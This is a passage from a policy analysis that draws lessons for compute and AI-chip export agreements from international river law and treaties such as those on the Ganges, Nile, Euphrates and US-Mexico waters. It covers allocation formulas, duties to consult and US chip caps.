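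This makes a cutoff a weak punishment for breaking an agreement, at least at first. It also makes a cutoff less dangerous, because the downstream government has time to negotiate or find other suppliers, and has less reason to consider force than a government whose cities are running out of water.

Water can also be stockpiled, and the reservoir behind Egypt's Aswan High Dam can hold more than a year's average flow of the Nile. But a reservoir fills only as fast as the river flows, whereas companies can rush to buy chips and parts before a restriction takes effect. Chinese firms had collected more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American restrictions of December 2024, enough for 1 to 2 million Huawei processors by Epoch AI's estimate. An agreement that announced future limits without counting existing stocks would encourage the same kind of buying.

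Chips also remain usable for years after delivery, whereas irrigation water is gone once the crop has used it. A chip that trains a shopping assistant this year could be used to develop weapons next year, so the upstream state would want to know where its chips are and how they are being used. That calls for much more intrusive inspection than measuring a river's flow with a gauge at the border.

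Chipmaking machines last longer than chips, but a ban on servicing them, like the one in the MATCH Act, would still reduce their output. Tom's Hardware notes that ASML's machines produce every advanced chip China now makes, and that Chinese factories have been preparing for such a ban by using outside engineers and grey-market parts.

### Several upstream states

The chip industry has no single upstream end, unlike the upper Rio Grande, where Mexico had no water to withhold from the United States in return. Beaumier and Cartwright divide the industry into four networks (design, raw materials, manufacturing equipment and assembled chips) and find that the US is central only in design. Other states can also restrict supplies, as Japan did in 2019 when it tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. South Korea is upstream of China for memory, and China is upstream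 of both Japan and South Korea for gallium.

Mutual dependence makes an agreement easier to enforce, because each side can answer a breach by withholding something the other needs. The US and China reached their truce over rare earths in late 2025 after each had done this. But mutual dependence also makes an agreement harder to reach, because more governments have to take part. An American promise to supply China is less reliable if the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Taiwan can withhold another part of the supply chain, and an American ban is less effective if they keep selling.

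### Private sellers

Governments usually control the dams and canals on a shared river, although private users can interfere, as Mexico's pecan farmers did in 2020. Chips belong to companies, whose interests may differ from those of their governments.

According to Reuters, the US decision to allow H200 sales followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule on overseas data centres could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). ASML, by contrast, has become less dependent on China, which Potkin reports provided about 16 percent of its sales in the first half of 2026, less than half the share of two years earlier.

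Chinese companies also disagree with their government. Brookings points out that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent compete with Huawei in cloud computing and would rather not depend on it for chips. But Beijing decides how many foreign chips they may import.

Private ownership makes it easier to agree on supply, because the sellers want to sell and the buyers already pay them. The same incentives make limits harder to agree on and to police. Governments also find it harder to guarantee delivery. In 1906 the US government could promise Mexico a fixed volume of water because it could build the works to deliver it. An export licence only permits a sale, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November without explaining why. A government that wanted to guarantee chips would have to buy them itself or order a company to sell.

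### A growing supply

A river's flow varies around an average that usually changes slowly, although climate change is now shifting it on many rivers. A fixed volume of water can therefore remain a meaningful share of the flow for decades. Compute has no such stable average, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's annual output to rise from the equivalent of 23 million H100 chips in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. A yearly quota equal to a tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be little more than 2 percent of its 2028 output.

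Growth makes a first agreement easier, since the downstream state can receive more each year without the upstream state giving up anything it already has. It also makes the agreement harder to keep fair, because any fixed number soon goes out of date.

The parties would also have to agree on what to count. Countries that share a river can measure its water in cubic metres, but chips differ in several ways. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2028 output would be about 1 percent of Nvidia's measured by processing speed, but 3.2 percent measured by memory bandwidth, which is how quickly a chip can fetch data. A state under a cap would prefer the measure that made its chips count for less.

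### Gaining from denial

An upstream state usually takes water to grow crops or generate electricity, and the harm to its neighbour is a side effect. There are exceptions. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Ukraine blocked the canal that supplied most of the peninsula's fresh water, and Russian forces reopened it in 2022.

Chip export controls are often meant to weaken the buyer. Steinfeld quotes a 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that export controls could impose costs on adversaries and "over time, degrade their battlefield capabilities". CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the real target of the controls is advanced AI, which they restrict by limiting access to chips. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also stresses AI's growing role in military power and cyber operations, but warns of evasion and lost sales for American companies.

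This is probably the most serious obstacle of the six. If an upstream state wants water for its own farms, its neighbour can in principle pay it more than the crops are worth. But when the upstream state wants its neighbour to be weaker, the payment also has to make up for a loss of security, and there may be no price that both would accept. Rival states might still agree to both limit their compute rather than share it.

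The US does not seem to regard every chip this way, since it was willing to let China buy the H200 in return for a 25 percent tariff. Brookings doubts that a lead of a few months in AI matters much, but its evidence is mainly about business use, where a slightly weaker model is often good enough. That may not be true for cyberattacks or weapons.

| Difference from a river | Effect on agreement | Treaty part most affected |
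|---|---|---|
| The buyer can build its own supply | Harder to sustain | Payments and concessions |
| Delivered chips keep working | Calmer disputes, weaker penalties | Inspection |
| Several states are upstream | Harder to reach, easier to enforce | Membership and issue linkage |
| Companies own the chips | Easier for supply, harder for limits | Delivery obligations |
| Supply keeps growing | Easier to start, harder to maintain | Allocation formula |
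| Denial can be a goal in itself | Much harder | Suspension and exit |

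## Upstream states without a treaty

An upstream government that gains from withholding a supply may see no reason to sign a treaty about it. On a river, it still has some duties to its neighbours under general international law, mostly about what it must do before it acts. Hardly any of these duties apply to chips. Downstream states on rivers have also sometimes extracted promises from upstream states without a full agreement.

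### From absolute sovereignty to equitable use

The Harmon doctrine of absolute sovereignty over water comes from Judson Harmon's 1895 opinion on the Rio Grande. Harmon accepted that a nation could consent to limits, but the United States had promised Mexico only to keep the river navigable. In his view, American farmers could therefore divert water as long as boats could still pass.

The US government never relied on this theory alone. Congress had called for talks with Mexico in 1890, and Criddle and Fox-Decent note that the State Department was pursuing them well before Harmon wrote. His opinion mainly helped the government resist Mexico's claims for money.

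The US Supreme Court soon rejected the same reasoning in disputes between American states. In 1907 it held that Kansas and Colorado had equal rights in the Arkansas River and that each was entitled to a fair division of the water. In 1931 it ruled on New Jersey's complaint that New York was diverting water from the Delaware. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that New York had the physical power to cut off all the water within its borders, but could not be allowed to use that power to destroy the interests of the states downstream. He added that New Jersey could not insist that the river arrive undiminished. The principle that each state on a river is entitled to a reasonable share of its use is known as equitable use.

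International lawyers took much longer to write the principle down. The UN's International Law Commission worked on a text from 1974 to 1994, and the General Assembly adopted the *UN Convention on the Law of the Non-navigational Uses of International Watercourses* in 1997 by more than a hundred votes to three. China, Turkey and Burundi voted against it, and Egypt and Ethiopia abstained.

The convention lists factors for states to weigh in deciding what share is fair, but gives no formula. The factors include the population that depends on the river, existing and potential uses, and whether a state has an alternative of comparable value. States must also take "all appropriate measures" to avoid causing significant harm to one another, which requires effort but doesn't guarantee that no harm will occur. The two principles can conflict, since a dam may be a reasonable use of the river for a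 poor upstream country and still hurt farmers downstream. McCaffrey, one of the five lawyers who guided the drafting, reads them together in *Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses*. On his reading, harm leads to negotiations, which should produce a result that is fair to both sides, possibly with compensation.

The rules on prior notice are more exact. A state planning a project that could do its neighbours significant harm must first send them the technical data. The neighbours have six months to reply, or a year if the project is hard to assess, and work can't start in that period without their consent. If they object and give reasons, they can ask for another six months' pause while the two sides negotiate. This can delay a project by about eighteen months. After that the planning state may build, but its duties on fairness and harm continue.

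A state can skip the wait if the project is extremely urgent for public safety or an equally important interest. It can also withhold data vital to its defence. If negotiations fail, the only procedure one party can impose on another is an inquiry by a fact-finding commission. The parties must consider the commission's recommendations but need not follow them.

Few important upstream states have joined the UN Watercourses Convention. Botswana became the 42nd party in January 2026, according to HPA Center, a water-policy organisation, but China, Turkey and Ethiopia remain outside. Many lawyers, including McCaffrey, nevertheless regard equitable use, the avoidance of significant harm and prior notice as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed. The International Court of Justice treated the first two as customary law in 2022, according to Just Security's *Himalayan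 Water Disputes Awaken the Tensions and Promises of the UN Watercourses*, in a dispute over the river Silala between Chile and Bolivia, neither of which was a party to the convention.

### What the duty to consult requires

Lake Lanoux lies in the French Pyrenees and drains into Spain through the river Carol. The French electricity company EDF wanted to dam the lake to enlarge it from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and send the water down another valley to generate power. A tunnel would return an equal amount to the Carol before the border. The French government at first offered to return only as much as Spanish users needed, but in 1954 it agreed to return everything. Spain still objected because a river that had always flowed naturally would depend on decisions made in France, and it argued that France needed its consent.

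In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), the Arbitral Tribunal found no rule that stops a state from putting itself in a position to seriously injure its neighbour, so long as it is pursuing its own legitimate interests. The tribunal would not presume that France would act in bad faith. France could not cut off the River Carol without also drying out French farms, and doing so would expose it to reprisals along the whole frontier. That reassurance would be weaker for chips, because an upstream government may want to cause the damage that a cutoff does.

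The arbitrators also refused to give Spain a veto, because Spain could then have blocked a French project arbitrarily. But France had to consider every Spanish interest that the works might affect, including those not protected by a legal right, and satisfy them as far as its own aims allowed. A state that broke off talks without justification, caused abnormal delays or systematically refused to consider the other side's proposals would be in breach of its obligations.

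Spain lost the case but did fairly well in the negotiations. The *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*, signed in 1958 and amended in 1970, requires France to return at least 20 million cubic metres of water a year, even if it diverts less. It also allows a Spanish official to enter the works at any time.

The International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) shows how little a state may lose by failing to consult. The river forms the border between the two countries, and a 1975 treaty requires each to inform a joint commission before authorising a project that could harm the other. Uruguay gave two pulp mills their first environmental permits without informing the commission, and let construction begin before the period for negotiation was over. The judges found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay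 had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate, and by eleven to three that it had not broken its duties on pollution.

The court refused to order the demolition of the one mill then operating, because Uruguay had been free to build once the talks failed in February 2006. It also awarded Argentina no compensation. The judges considered their finding that Uruguay had broken the rules to be sufficient satisfaction.

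A state that actually takes most of the water has a weaker legal position. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989 under public pressure over the environmental effects, and in October 1992 Czechoslovakia diverted the river into a canal on its own side. In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken the treaty but kept its right to a fair share of the river. The court also found that Czechoslovakia had taken 80 to 90 percent of the flow for its own use before returning it downstream, and that this was out of proportion to the injury it had suffered.

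As in the Lanoux award, the International Court of Justice held that building the means to divert the river was not in itself unlawful. Czechoslovakia had done nothing wrong during the year of construction, the court reasoned, because it could still have abandoned the works if the two sides had reached an agreement. By the time of the breach, the dam was almost ready and Hungary, the downstream state, had little left to bargain with. The court told Hungary and Slovakia, which had inherited the project, to negotiate a solution. Criddle and Fox-Decent report that the two states made little progress for nearly two decades.

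All three disputes reached judges because the governments had agreed to have them decided that way. France and Spain had a 1929 arbitration treaty, Hungary and Slovakia signed a special agreement, and Argentina and Uruguay had accepted the court's authority in their 1975 treaty. China, Turkey and Ethiopia have made no such commitment about their main shared rivers. Their neighbours can cite the same duties but have had to rely on other kinds of pressure.

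### China and the Mekong

Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam signed an agreement on the Mekong in 1995 and set up the Mekong River Commission to apply it. China, where the river rises, did not join but became a "dialogue partner" in 1996. About a sixth of the Mekong's annual flow comes from China, but the share is much larger in the dry season, when the downstream countries need water most.

The downstream states have mainly obtained information from China. In 2002 China agreed to send the commission rainfall and water-level readings from two stations during the flood season. A severe drought struck the lower Mekong in 2019, and in April 2020 the American consultancy Eyes on Earth published a study, funded by the US government, arguing that Chinese dams had held back water while the upper basin was unusually wet. China rejected the study, and other researchers questioned its methods. The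 bad publicity may still have helped persuade China, which extended the agreement to the whole year a few months later.

Downstream governments can learn from the readings how much water is coming, but not what the dam operators plan to do next. At the start of 2021 the flow from China's Jinghong dam fell by about half, and China notified its neighbours only several days later. It said the cause was maintenance on power lines.

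China has also released water as a favour. During the 2016 drought, it released extra water at Vietnam's request, shortly before hosting the first summit of Lancang-Mekong Cooperation, a regional body in which it plays a leading role. The release helped Vietnam, but Vietnam has no right to the same help in the next drought.

The downstream states have not pressed very hard for more. Criddle and Fox-Decent count over three hundred hydroelectric dams in the basin, many of them outside China, and note that China has invested heavily in dams throughout the region. A government that wants Chinese money for its own dam is in a weak position to object to China's dams. As of 2026, China has not joined the 1995 agreement, and no treaty sets how much water it must let through.

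### Turkey and the Euphrates

In a protocol signed with Syria in July 1987, Turkey promised to let an average of more than 500 cubic metres a second cross the border, roughly half the natural flow of the Euphrates. The promise applied while Turkey filled the reservoir behind its new Atatürk dam, and afterwards until Turkey, Syria and Iraq agreed on a final division of the water. If the flow fell short in one month, Turkey would make up the difference in the next.

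Syria's leverage was its support for the PKK, the Kurdish insurgents in Turkey. At the same time, the two governments signed a security protocol in which Syria promised to restrain such groups. Syria didn't fully keep that promise, and it continued to shelter the PKK's leader until Turkey threatened war in 1998.

Because Turkey had promised only an average flow, it had a lot of freedom over when to release the water. In January 1990 it stopped almost the entire flow of the Euphrates for a month to begin filling the reservoir. It had given notice and released extra water in the preceding weeks, so it could argue that it had kept its promise. Syria and Iraq protested. Iraq, farther down the river, was not a party to the protocol and had to negotiate separately with Syria for a share of whatever Turkey let through.

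The final division never came, and the temporary promise is nearly forty years old. In the drought of 2021, Kurdish authorities in northern Syria reported flows of around 200 cubic metres a second and accused Turkey of withholding water. Turkey blamed the lack of rain. There was no neutral body to measure the flow and examine how Turkey ran its dams, so Syria had no agreed way to show whether Turkey was withholding water.

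Iraq has tried both international law and commercial incentives. In 2023 it joined a separate 1992 UN water convention, and Jordan has since followed, according to HPA Center's *Jordan joins the UN Water Convention as water scarcity and climate pressures* (2026). Turkey is not a party, so Iraq's membership gives Turkey no new obligations. In November 2025 Iraq agreed to use oil revenue to pay for water projects built by Turkish companies. The agreement gives Turkey a commercial reason to cooperate, but Iraq still had no permanent share of the river at the start of 2026.

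### Ethiopia and the Nile

Egypt had a stronger army than Ethiopia, better connections abroad and much older claims to the water. A 1959 treaty with Sudan gave Egypt 55.5 billion cubic metres a year, about two-thirds of the Nile's average flow. Ethiopia, where most of that water originates, was not a party to the treaty and never accepted the division.

For decades Egypt could discourage foreign lenders from financing large dams upstream. Ethiopia began the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in 2011 and paid for most of it with taxes, loans from state banks and bonds sold to its own citizens. Egypt therefore lost its most useful means of stopping the project.

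In 2015 Egypt, Ethiopia and Sudan signed a declaration that endorsed equitable use and avoiding significant harm. They also promised to agree on guidelines for filling and operating the dam, but they never did. They disagreed mainly about drought. Egypt wanted a binding commitment to release set amounts of water in a run of dry years, and Ethiopia feared that this would limit its future use of the river and confirm Egypt's old claims.

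Egypt then tried several kinds of pressure short of war. It brought in the US as a mediator, which suspended some aid to Ethiopia in 2020 after Ethiopia refused to sign the draft agreement. Egypt took the dispute to the UN Security Council, which in 2021 only encouraged the parties to resume talks. It also held military exercises with Sudan and said all options were open. Ethiopia began filling the reservoir in July 2020, continued every rainy season until 2024, and inaugurated the dam in September 2025.

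Egypt did get some of what it wanted. Ethiopia filled the reservoir over five years, although it had its own reason to go slowly, since it was still building the dam. Egypt avoided the shortages it had feared because rainfall was good for most of that time and it could draw on its own large reservoir at Aswan. A long drought will be a harder test, and there are still no agreed rules for one. After floods in Sudan in autumn 2025, Egypt accused Ethiopia of releasing water recklessly, which Ethiopia denied.

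In January 2026 President Trump offered to restart American mediation. The upstream states have their own treaty, the Nile Basin Cooperative Framework Agreement, which they wrote largely without Egypt and based on the principles of the UN convention. Criddle and Fox-Decent list Egypt and Sudan among the four countries that have not joined.

Syria was much weaker than Egypt but got a firmer promise. One likely reason is that Syria could offer to stop doing something Turkey objected to, whereas Egypt mostly threatened harm that it was reluctant to carry out. Three rivers are a small sample, but they suggest that a downstream state needs something specific to trade and should bargain before the upstream state finishes building.

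### The law on chips

River law is based on the idea that several states share one natural resource. A chip belongs to the company that made or bought it, so the customary rules on rivers don't extend to it. The general rule for trade is closer to the Harmon doctrine. When Nicaragua complained of an American embargo, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that a state need not keep trading with another for longer than it sees fit, unless it has made a legal commitment to do so. The court still ruled against the embargo because it breached the two countries' treaty of friendship and commerce.

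The US and China have both made such a commitment as members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI of the GATT, the WTO's main agreement on goods, bans export restrictions other than taxes and similar charges. The ban has worked against a chokepoint before. China set quotas on its rare earth exports, which it defended mainly as a way to conserve resources. The US, the European Union and Japan complained to the WTO in 2012. The WTO ruled against China in 2014, and China dropped the quotas a few months later.

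A defence based on security is much harder to overcome. Article XXI allows a government to take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain circumstances, including a war or other international emergency and trade in goods that supply a military. The US holds that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2019 a panel held that it could check whether an emergency existed, but accepted Russia's defence of its restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. On 9 December 2022 other panels rejected the security defence of American steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency serious enough.

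Three days later China filed a WTO complaint (DS615) against the American chip controls of October 2022. Kanth (2022), in *Trade*, reported China's argument that the US was stretching the idea of national security too far. A US spokesperson quoted in TechNode's *China seeks shelter from WTO against US chip sanctions* (2022) replied that the WTO was not the right place to discuss national security.

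China would probably have a harder case than the countries that challenged the steel tariffs. The US could point to military uses of advanced chips, and the part of the exception that covers military supplies would not require it to prove an emergency. Even a victory might not help China much. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the US has blocked the appointment of new members. A losing government can therefore appeal and leave the ruling without legal force. In 2025 the WTO still listed DS615 as in consultations, the first stage of a dispute.

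WTO members must consult only after another member complains about a measure. A government planning an export control has no duty to warn the countries that depend on the product or to weigh their interests. If a member does complain, the government can also largely decide who else joins the talks. Taiwan asked to join the consultations on DS615, citing its 26 percent share of the world's semiconductor revenue, according to a letter from the US Trade Representative's office. WTO rules made its request subject to American agreement. Russia also asked to join, but the US refused because of the invasion of Ukraine, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. The UN Watercourses Convention, by contrast, entitles every state on a river to take part in consultations on an agreement that covers the whole river.

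The GATT lets a government restrict exports of a product in short supply, but the government must respect the principle that all members are entitled to "an equitable share" of the international supply. This condition applies only to the exception for shortages, so a government that relies on the security exception avoids it. Both the US and China now defend their controls on chips and minerals on security grounds.

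A compute agreement could add a duty of prior notice, but copying the river version would cause problems because six months' public notice of a chip restriction would give buyers time to stockpile, as Chinese companies did with foreign memory. A downstream state that learns of a planned dam can't store years of river water before the dam opens. Negotiators might instead require confidential talks between governments, or let a restriction take effect at once but lapse after a few months unless the upstream state has consulted the affected countries.

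## Formulas for dividing a shared supply

Once an upstream state agrees to share, the two sides need an allocation formula, a rule that sets each party's share of the available supply. In a year of average flow, very different formulas can give the same result. The choice of formula matters most in a dry year, when it determines who goes short.

### Who bears a shortage

Suppose a river normally carries 100 units of water and the downstream state gets 40 of them. The table shows what that state would get under four formulas if the flow fell to 60 units.

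| Formula | Downstream state's share of 60 units | Who bears the shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 40 units a year for the downstream state | 40 | Upstream state |
| 60 units a year for the upstream state | 0 | Downstream state |
| 40 percent for the downstream state | 24 | Both, in proportion |
| At least 40 units a year for the downstream state, averaged over five years | Any amount, if the upstream state makes up the difference later | Downstream state now, upstream state later |

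Negotiators can also combine these rules in a sliding schedule, with a different rule for each range of flow. India and Pakistan avoided most of the problem on the Indus by dividing whole rivers between them.

Dividing a supply by percentage gives neither side a definite amount to plan around, even though it may look like the fairest formula. It also requires measuring the whole supply, whereas a fixed volume requires only a gauge at the border.

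Upstream states seldom promise a fixed volume without an exception for drought. Criddle and Fox-Decent note that the 1906 treaty on the upper Rio Grande commits the United States to deliver 60,000 acre-feet a year to Mexico. But in an extraordinary drought, the US may cut Mexico's deliveries in the same proportion as those to its own farmers on the same irrigation system. Mexico therefore gets a fixed volume in most years and something closer to a percentage in such droughts.

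### The Ganges schedule

India operates a barrage, a low dam with gates, at Farakka on the Ganges, just before the river enters Bangladesh. The barrage diverts water into a canal to flush silt from the port of Kolkata. In December 1996 the two countries signed the *Treaty on Sharing of the Ganga/Ganges Waters at Farakka*, which divides the flow in each ten-day period of the dry season, from 1 January to 31 May. The treaty expires on 12 December 2026, and Hindustan Times' *India-Bangladesh Ganga water treaty nears expiry* (2026) notes that its last sharing season is already over.

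When the river's flow is 70,000 cubic feet a second or less, each country gets half the water. Between 70,000 and 75,000, Bangladesh gets 35,000 and India gets the rest. Above 75,000, India gets 40,000, about as much as its canal can carry, and Bangladesh gets the rest.

| Flow at Farakka (cubic feet a second) | India | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 72,000 | 37,000 | 35,000 |
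| 90,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 |

The two countries therefore take turns bearing a shortage. As the flow falls from 90,000 to 75,000, Bangladesh loses all 15,000. India loses the next 5,000, and below 70,000 they share further losses equally. The shares don't jump where one rule replaces another. At exactly 70,000, for example, both rules give each country 35,000, so a small measurement error can't make a large difference to either side.

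In the driest weeks, from 11 March to 10 May, another rule overrides the equal split. The two countries take turns receiving a guaranteed 35,000, and the other gets what is left. Bangladesh has the guarantee in the periods starting on 11 March, 1 April and 21 April, and India has it in the period after each of these. If the flow in early April is 60,000, Bangladesh gets 35,000 and India 25,000. In the next ten days, the same flow would give India 35,000 and Bangladesh 25,000.

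The alternation hardly changes the totals. At the average flows the treaty lists for 1949 to 1988, India would get about 32,200 over the six periods and Bangladesh about 32,400. But the alternation lets each country know in advance when it will have a fairly full supply. H. D. Deve Gowda, then India's prime minister, told the Parliament of India (1996) that the formula took account of both sides' minimum needs. Still, a country can get very little in the periods when it has no guarantee. At a flow of 52,000, it would get only 17,000.

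If the flow falls below 50,000, the governments must consult immediately and make emergency adjustments according to "equity, fair play and no harm to either party". The treaty gives no figure for Bangladesh's share in this case, when Bangladesh would need one most. A 1977 agreement had guaranteed Bangladesh at least 80 percent of its scheduled share however low the river fell.

Under the 1996 treaty, India and Bangladesh are supposed to review the formula every five years. If they can't agree on changes, India must still release at least 90 percent of Bangladesh's share. At a flow of 60,000 cubic feet per second, that would be 27,000 instead of 30,000. Bangladesh would still get most of its share during a deadlock, but any loss of water would fall on Bangladesh, which gives India less reason to compromise.

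A more basic weakness is that the formula divides only the water that reaches Farakka. *The Ganges Water Treaty of 1996* (2022) gives the lowest flow in the upper reaches as about 150,000 cubic feet a second, of which the Indian states of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar divert 90,000. On those figures, Bangladesh's half of the remaining 60,000 is a fifth of the original flow. If the two states divert more, both countries' shares at Farakka shrink, but India keeps the extra water. The treaty requires India only to make "every effort" to protect the flow.

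A chip agreement could have the same weakness. A government that promised another country a tenth of its chip exports could reduce the amount by keeping more chips at home. Promising a tenth of production instead would prevent this.

### Two rivers, two formulas

The *Treaty Between the United States of America and Mexico* (1944) covers the Colorado, where the US is upstream, and the lower Rio Grande, where much of the water comes from Mexican tributaries.

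On the Colorado, Mexico gets a guaranteed 1.5 million acre-feet a year, and up to 1.7 million when there is a surplus. Mexico draws up the monthly delivery schedule, within limits, and can change a month's delivery by up to 20 percent with thirty days' notice.

On the Rio Grande, the US gets a third of the water that reaches the main river from six Mexican tributaries. That share must average at least 350,000 acre-feet a year over five years. If the tributaries deliver an average of 1.5 million acre-feet, the US gets 500,000. If they deliver 900,000, a third would be only 300,000, so the minimum applies and Mexico has to give up some of its own two-thirds. The minimum protects the US from the problem at Farakka, because Mexico can't reduce its obligation below 350,000 by using more water before it reaches the main river. But the US can't control which months, or even which years, the water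 arrives in.

The treaty also handles drought differently on the two rivers. In an extraordinary drought on the Colorado, the US can reduce Mexico's water in the same proportion as its own consumption. If American use falls by 10 percent, Mexico gets 1.35 million acre-feet and has no claim to the missing 150,000 later. On the Rio Grande, Mexico has to make up any shortfall in the next five-year cycle. The treaty doesn't define an extraordinary drought for either river.

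### How averaging let debts build up

A five-year average suits a river with erratic rainfall, because Mexico can deliver less in dry years and more in wet ones. But it also lets Mexico postpone deliveries without breaking the treaty. Mexico has reason to do this, because its farmers want the water now and a heavy storm might later supply what Mexico owes.

The treaty makes waiting even more attractive. If the American share of at least two of the large border reservoirs fills up, the cycle ends early and all water debts are cancelled. This makes sense for the US, which would have nowhere to store more water. It has also happened often. *Mexico Meets Minimum Annual Water Delivery to the US Despite Extreme Drought* (Sánchez Jiménez, 2026) reports that the cycle that began in October 2025 is the 37th. Only about 16 full five-year cycles would have fit since 1944, so most must have ended early.

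Waiting has worked less well as the region has become drier. The Congressional Research Service's *1944 U.S.-Mexico Water Treaty* (2026) notes that Mexico has missed its target for a cycle several times since 1994, and mentions drought and Mexico's water management as possible causes. In the cycle that ended in October 2025, Mexico delivered 884,861 of the required 1,750,000 acre-feet, according to the IBWC, the two countries' joint water commission. With less than six months left, Mexico had delivered only 530,730 acre-feet, as KUSI's *Water deliveries to Mexico resume* (2025) reported.

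That left a debt of 865,139 acre-feet, nearly two and a half years' worth of minimum deliveries, which Mexico must repay by October 2030. Some of the water Mexico had already delivered late came from El Cuchillo, Monterrey's main reservoir. Plaza de Armas' *Piden texanos más agua… EU dará menos* (2026) reports that Mexico sent 410 million cubic metres from it in 2025, equal to ten months of the city's consumption. El Cuchillo is on the San Juan, and the treaty gives all of that river's water to Mexico.

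### The dispute of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the US refused a request to send Colorado River water to Tijuana, citing Mexico's shortfalls in water deliveries from the Rio Grande. Times of San Diego's *State Department's Denial of Extra Colorado River Water for Tijuana Raises Concerns* (2025) described this as the first refusal in 81 years, and noted that Texas, whose farmers were waiting for the Rio Grande water, gets no water from the Colorado.

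Such deliveries had averaged only 1,678 acre-feet a year from 2020 to 2024, about a tenth of one percent of Mexico's share of the Colorado River. The US was refusing to carry the water by a convenient route through California, which it has to approve every year, but it did not cut the 1.5 million acre-feet that the treaty guarantees. It resumed the deliveries by early May, after Mexico agreed to send more water to Texas.

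The cycle ended that October with the debt unpaid, and The Texas Tribune reported that members of Congress from Texas wanted the issue included in trade talks. President Trump then threatened an extra 5 percent tariff on Mexican goods. Fortune (2025) reported that the two governments reached a deal days later, on 12 December, for Mexico to release 202,000 acre-feet of water. Their joint statement left room for retaliation by allowing each country to "act sovereignly" if the other failed to comply, subject to its treaty obligations.

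A broader understanding followed at the end of January. According to USDA's *Securing Critical Water Resources for South Texas Agriculture* (2026), Mexico promised at least 350,000 acre-feet in each year of the current cycle and a detailed plan to repay the debt, and the two sides agreed to meet every month. The annual minimum should prevent Mexico from leaving most of its deliveries until the end of the cycle, but it covers only this cycle and doesn't change the treaty.

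Mexico met the first year's minimum in October 2026 despite an extreme drought, as US agriculture secretary Brooke Rollins confirmed. But only 3,159 acre-feet counted towards the old debt. El Economista's *Abona México 0.36% del agua adeudada a Estados Unidos* (2026) calculates that Mexico would have to deliver about 60 percent more than the usual average every year until 2030 to clear the rest and meet the new minimums. A reset looks unlikely for now, because the two border reservoirs were only 28 and 17 percent full in late October.

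Meanwhile, Mexico has agreed to take less from the Colorado. Plaza de Armas reports that the US will deliver 16.7 percent less than the guaranteed amount in 2027 and 2028 because water is scarce. That is about 250,000 acre-feet a year, and the treaty's drought clause wouldn't entitle Mexico to recover it later. Mexican farmers may find it hard to accept that Mexico owes water after a drought but the US doesn't.

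### Whether having two rivers steadied the treaty

Each country is upstream on one river, so if one breached the treaty, the other could in theory withhold water in return. Mexico has more to lose, because its guaranteed share of the Colorado is more than four times what it owes on the Rio Grande. Roberto Constantino, a water researcher quoted by El Economista, estimates that Baja California's border cities get more than 80 percent of their water from American deliveries. If Mexico left the treaty to escape its water debt, it would put that supply at risk. Constantino thinks Mexico should prepare to revise the treaty, but not while trade relations with the US are so tense.

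This dependence was not enough to make Mexico deliver on time, perhaps because American retaliation on the Colorado would mainly hurt Baja California, while many of the farmers who want to keep the Rio Grande water are in Chihuahua, hundreds of miles away.

The US has reasons for restraint too. As the Colorado has dried up, the US has relied on Mexico to accept reductions and to store some of its water in American reservoirs. The Congressional Research Service notes that until recently the two governments mostly handled the Colorado and the Rio Grande as separate issues. Two bills in Congress would link Mexico's requests for some Colorado deliveries to its performance on the Rio Grande. That would give the US a stronger threat but might make Mexico less cooperative on the Colorado.

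The threat that seems to have worked in December 2025 was a tariff, which would have affected far more of Mexico's economy than the refusal of water to Tijuana. Covering two rivers in one treaty has therefore probably done more to keep the treaty in force than to make Mexico comply with it. The US and China have already used chips and minerals against each other, and would find it hard to keep a dispute over one from spreading to the other.

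### Country caps on chips

The US has written two allocation formulas for chips, both of them unilateral rules that it can change without the buyers' consent.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 exempted 18 allies, kept China and other adversaries shut out, and capped exports to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule allocated each capped country 790 million units of total processing performance for 2025 to 2027. The government would presume in favour of granting licences up to that limit and against granting them beyond it.

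The cap equalled about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s over three years, or around 0.2 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Small orders didn't count towards the cap, and approved companies could get separate allowances. But the basic allocation was the same for every country, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could buy no more under it than Malta, with about half a million. The principle of equitable use, by contrast, requires river states to consider how many people depend on the water.

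The cap also distributed risk differently from most river formulas. It limited what the downstream country could buy but did not guarantee the country any supply. In a shortage, the country might have received much less than its allocation, and if production had grown faster than expected, the US and its exempt allies would have kept nearly all the increase.

No country ever reached its cap under the rule. In May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, the US announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. A year later, as Rosenbaum and Levitt describe, the Government Accountability Office found that this announcement was a rule that the government should have submitted to Congress. The finding had little practical effect because the office couldn't force anyone to apply the caps. River states can abandon a formula too, but a downstream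 state with a treaty then at least has a legal claim.

### A share tied to American sales

In January 2026, the US capped sales of H200-class chips to China using a percentage formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule limits total shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of shipments of the same chip to American customers for use in the US. The count runs from the chip's first commercial shipment in the US to the date of the licence application.

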